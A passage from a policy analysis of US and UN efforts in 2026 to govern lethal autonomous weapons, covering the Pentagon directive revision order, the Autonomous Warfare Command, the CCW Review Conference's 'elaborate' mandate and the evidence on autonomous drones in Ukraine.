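On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for AI systems to respect the chain of command, the concept that American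 diplomats had preferred at the UN. It never mentions human judgment, the directive's main standard, so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or drop that standard.

The memorandum also limits what suppliers can demand. No company may have the power to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that many observers saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. These terms would make it difficult for an AI company to enforce a stricter rule on human control than the Pentagon's own.

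Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would weaken testing and review, and that the weapons might then hit American troops, allied forces or local civilians. He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such a mistake so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent this and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

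Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes, such as updating the passages on AI, but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write the human role into law.

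On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft, as part of the annual defence bill, that would make the senior review a legal requirement. The draft would also oblige the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive's main sentence only requires a design that allows it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that people can supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or end an attack, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. A missile that nobody can overrule after launch might not meet those terms. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies for testing on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

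Some analysts thought the directive's definitions also needed attention. The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out much of the software that suggests targets to human planners. NOTUS reports that AI models helped American troops identify likely targets in Iran, and that this use came under scrutiny after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in the directive, because human approval of each strike offers little protection if it is based on bad information.

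It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text or report of one has been found. It is therefore unknown what a revision would require of humans, and the January 2023 version remains the latest available to the public.

The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to reorganise its forces around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th of the military's top-level combatant commands, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Hegseth wants it to both buy and use drones, so that troops and engineers can keep adapting them, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported. The command does not exist yet, but under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and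 the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The 2023 directive can slow constant adaptation. If engineers change an approved weapon's algorithms or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon needs senior approval again before development and before use. A drone team that wanted to add a new class of target within days would have to wait for both approvals or ask for a waiver, unless the revision has changed that rule.

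## What has happened since, in the talks and on the battlefield?

When Lipton's report appeared, a General Assembly committee had just backed Austria's resolution, and the CCW states had renewed their expert group's mandate four days earlier. Over the next three years, the Assembly voted for action by large majorities and the experts agreed on a text, but states did not begin negotiating a treaty.

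### Votes in New York and a mandate in Geneva

The full Assembly adopted the Austrian resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. Another resolution, which led to informal consultations in New York, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States again voted in favour and Russia against. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's text, but the committee still adopted it by 156 votes to 5. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution in committee, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

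These totals overstate the support for a treaty. The United States could vote yes in 2023 and 2024 while opposing any new law, because the resolutions did not commit any country to one. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution went a little further and asked the CCW states to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States may have withdrawn its support because of that phrase, but its administration had also changed.

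Lipton wrote that the states in Geneva had given themselves until the end of 2025 to keep studying the subject. That date was a preference rather than a deadline. The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) quotes the November 2023 mandate, under which the group should finish "as soon as possible preferably before the end of 2025". The group had to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, and it used the extra year. Describing its work as study was also slightly unfair, since the mandate required the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They were to do this "without prejudging its nature", so they could draft the parts of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding.

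The CCW struggled to hold its meetings in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the states had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In September 2025, three regional groups each said they could not find a candidate to chair that year's meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day and skip the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will.

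### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" when he presented them the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. By his account, they contain:

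- a description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons;
- a requirement of human judgment and control, with some detail on how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the principle that its users can understand its likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Such a description is an advance, because states had argued for more than a decade without agreeing on one. The requirement of human judgment and control combines the Pentagon's standard, judgment, with the one treaty supporters preferred, control.

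Austria was less impressed than the chair. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The delegate did not name the delegations, but Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Reuters that the United States and Russia had watered down the text, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Austria still accepted the elements as a solid basis and wanted the Review Conference to turn them into a mandate to negotiate. It said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

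Russia welcomed the same report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". China committed to neither side, saying only that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Reports of the final week in November contain almost nothing about what China's delegates did.

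### Rival plans for the Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious of the main proposals in October. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), it set aside 25 days for negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due at the end. It named no particular prohibitions, and its content was to build on the September elements. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version.

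The United States answered in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in the Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The US argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it.

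| Plan | What states would do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Negotiate a protocol in 25 days during 2027 | Binding |
| Schialer | Negotiate a protocol in 15 days a year, finishing in 2028 | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open |
| United States | Let the expert group develop an instrument over five years | Non-binding |
| Outcome on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Left open |

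The United States described its proposed rules as quick to adopt but wanted five years to write them, while the seven states proposed to draft a treaty in one. The American argument that such rules would be quicker to revise is stronger, because changing a protocol would need consensus again. A treaty would create separate regimes, since it binds only the states that join it, but non-binding rules would not bind even those states.

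Both camps could cite numbers. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reported that just over 70 states were ready to start negotiating from the experts' text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, barely more than half of the convention's 128 parties. Many governments evidently liked the idea of a treaty but had not said they were ready to negotiate one.

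### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia disrupted the opening of the conference on Monday 16 November by objecting to the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers. A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported the disruption that evening.

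Once the talks began, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Because the decisive drafting took place in private, the evidence for the exact sequence of wordings comes largely from this partisan source. The news agencies confirm the outcome and Russia's repeated objections.

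By Thursday evening, the operative parts of Schialer's text were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have returned the group to its 2023 task. The text also included "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

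On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, according to Løvold. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), the official 6 p.m. deadline passed while Russia was still raising objections and proposing minor amendments, and Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations.

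The supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then gave up the presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase was gone. Diplomats announced the deal at 4.30 a.m., as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

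The choice of verb matters less than the fight over it suggests, because the UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention also had a mandate to "elaborate" one. The Geneva mandate, however, is for states to elaborate "an instrument" rather than a convention, and that could turn out to be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture.

The night also shows that, under the consensus rule, a state can get a text changed without casting a formal veto. It can keep objecting while the others, who need its agreement, rewrite the text until it stops objecting. The expert group's mandate was expiring, so a deadlock would have left the CCW with no agreed process on autonomous weapons. The states that wanted a result had more to lose from that than the states content with no result. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on Friday.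 Brazil was one of the seven states that had proposed a treaty.

Russia also stood to lose if the conference collapsed. In September it had called the CCW the best possible forum and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A collapse would have given frustrated governments a strong reason to move to a forum where Russia has no veto. This may be why Russia accepted a new mandate at all, though no Russian explanation has appeared.

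Over the next two years, states must still work out the instrument "by consensus", and a later CCW meeting would have to agree, also by consensus, to adopt it as a binding protocol. A single government could therefore block the text, or accept it but prevent it from becoming binding.

### Achievement or delay?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She also conceded that people could view it negatively, since António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still work.

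Campaigners thought it proved the opposite. Stop Killer Robots regretted a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, said it regretted the outcome and again called for a treaty.

Nakamitsu's description is fair if the comparison is with the meetings of 2024 and 2025, when the CCW struggled to confirm its rules or find a chair. States now have an agreed set of elements and a date. Comparison with the 2023 mandate favours the campaigners, because the task then was to formulate elements of an instrument and is now to elaborate the instrument itself. The majority gained that one step in three years, but the nature of the instrument, which had divided the talks from the start, is still unspecified. The United States did not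 get its five years or an explicit promise that the result would be non-binding, but it can still insist on a non-binding result later.

Some advocates want states to pursue rules outside the CCW, an outcome Russia wanted to avoid. Løvold argues that states serious about the problem must now do so, and Hehir had urged them before the conference to use every route "both within and beyond" the CCW. Governments that could not get what they wanted by consensus in the CCW negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions outside it. A group of willing states could do so again, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote.

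The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties, and they would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that they had no part in writing. Supporters would have to rely on it to create a standard that shames countries outside it and discourages their suppliers. Such a treaty could be stronger than one negotiated in the CCW, where the major military powers take part and can keep the text weak, but it would bind fewer of the armies that matter most. After the night of 20 November, it is harder to argue that more talks in Geneva will produce both strong rules and the major powers' signatures.

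### Were killer drones becoming reality?

Three years after Lipton described killer drones as "approaching reality", journalists covering the Geneva conference gave different accounts of the battlefield.

Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that armies had used "semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In the same story, Hehir pointed to press reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News, cited activists as saying that drones that strike independently had been used "in some select instances". The AP added that they had not been widely rolled out. NPR wrote that humans remained in control for now, "albeit very remotely".

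These statements could all be true, because they address different questions. A few autonomous attacks in Ukraine would support Hehir without contradicting a reporter who says that people direct most strikes. It is harder to decide what counts as "autonomous", partly because armies have responded to jamming by automating the pilot's work one task at a time.

A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching the video it sends back. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and comes close to the enemy's jammers. Software can then keep the drone on course toward a vehicle the pilot has already marked. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, because a person still chose the target. If the jamming covers a wider area, the pilot never sees a target to mark, and the drone is useful only if it can search for and choose one itself.

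Both versions may use the same airframe, camera and explosive, with different software, so the last step is a short one. Jamming gives armies a reason to take it but doesn't force them to. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The cable keeps the pilot in charge, but it limits range and can snag.

Outsiders have great difficulty telling whether a pilot or the software chose a target, because video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same either way. The crew would know, and the drone's software might show it, but armies at war seldom give outsiders access to either. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their products do, campaigners to stress that the danger has arrived, and governments to insist that people remain in control. None of the November reports describes a specific attack in which investigators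 established that a machine chose the victim.

Casualty figures don't settle the matter either. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but the figure doesn't separate drones that choose their own targets from those that a person steers. Edwards similarly points out that much of the software used in Ukraine and the Middle East suggests targets to a human operator, who then decides.

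The experts' description of the weapon would help reporters and armies tell which systems qualify, if they adopted it. The December draft covers a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds and, on a plain reading, an air defence system in automatic mode. It does not cover a drone that only follows a marked vehicle, because that drone has not selected its target. As of November 2026, the public evidence of cheap drones selecting and attacking vehicles and people consists of press reports of early use in Ukraine, like the one about the Saker Scout, and there is no reliable count of the attacks.
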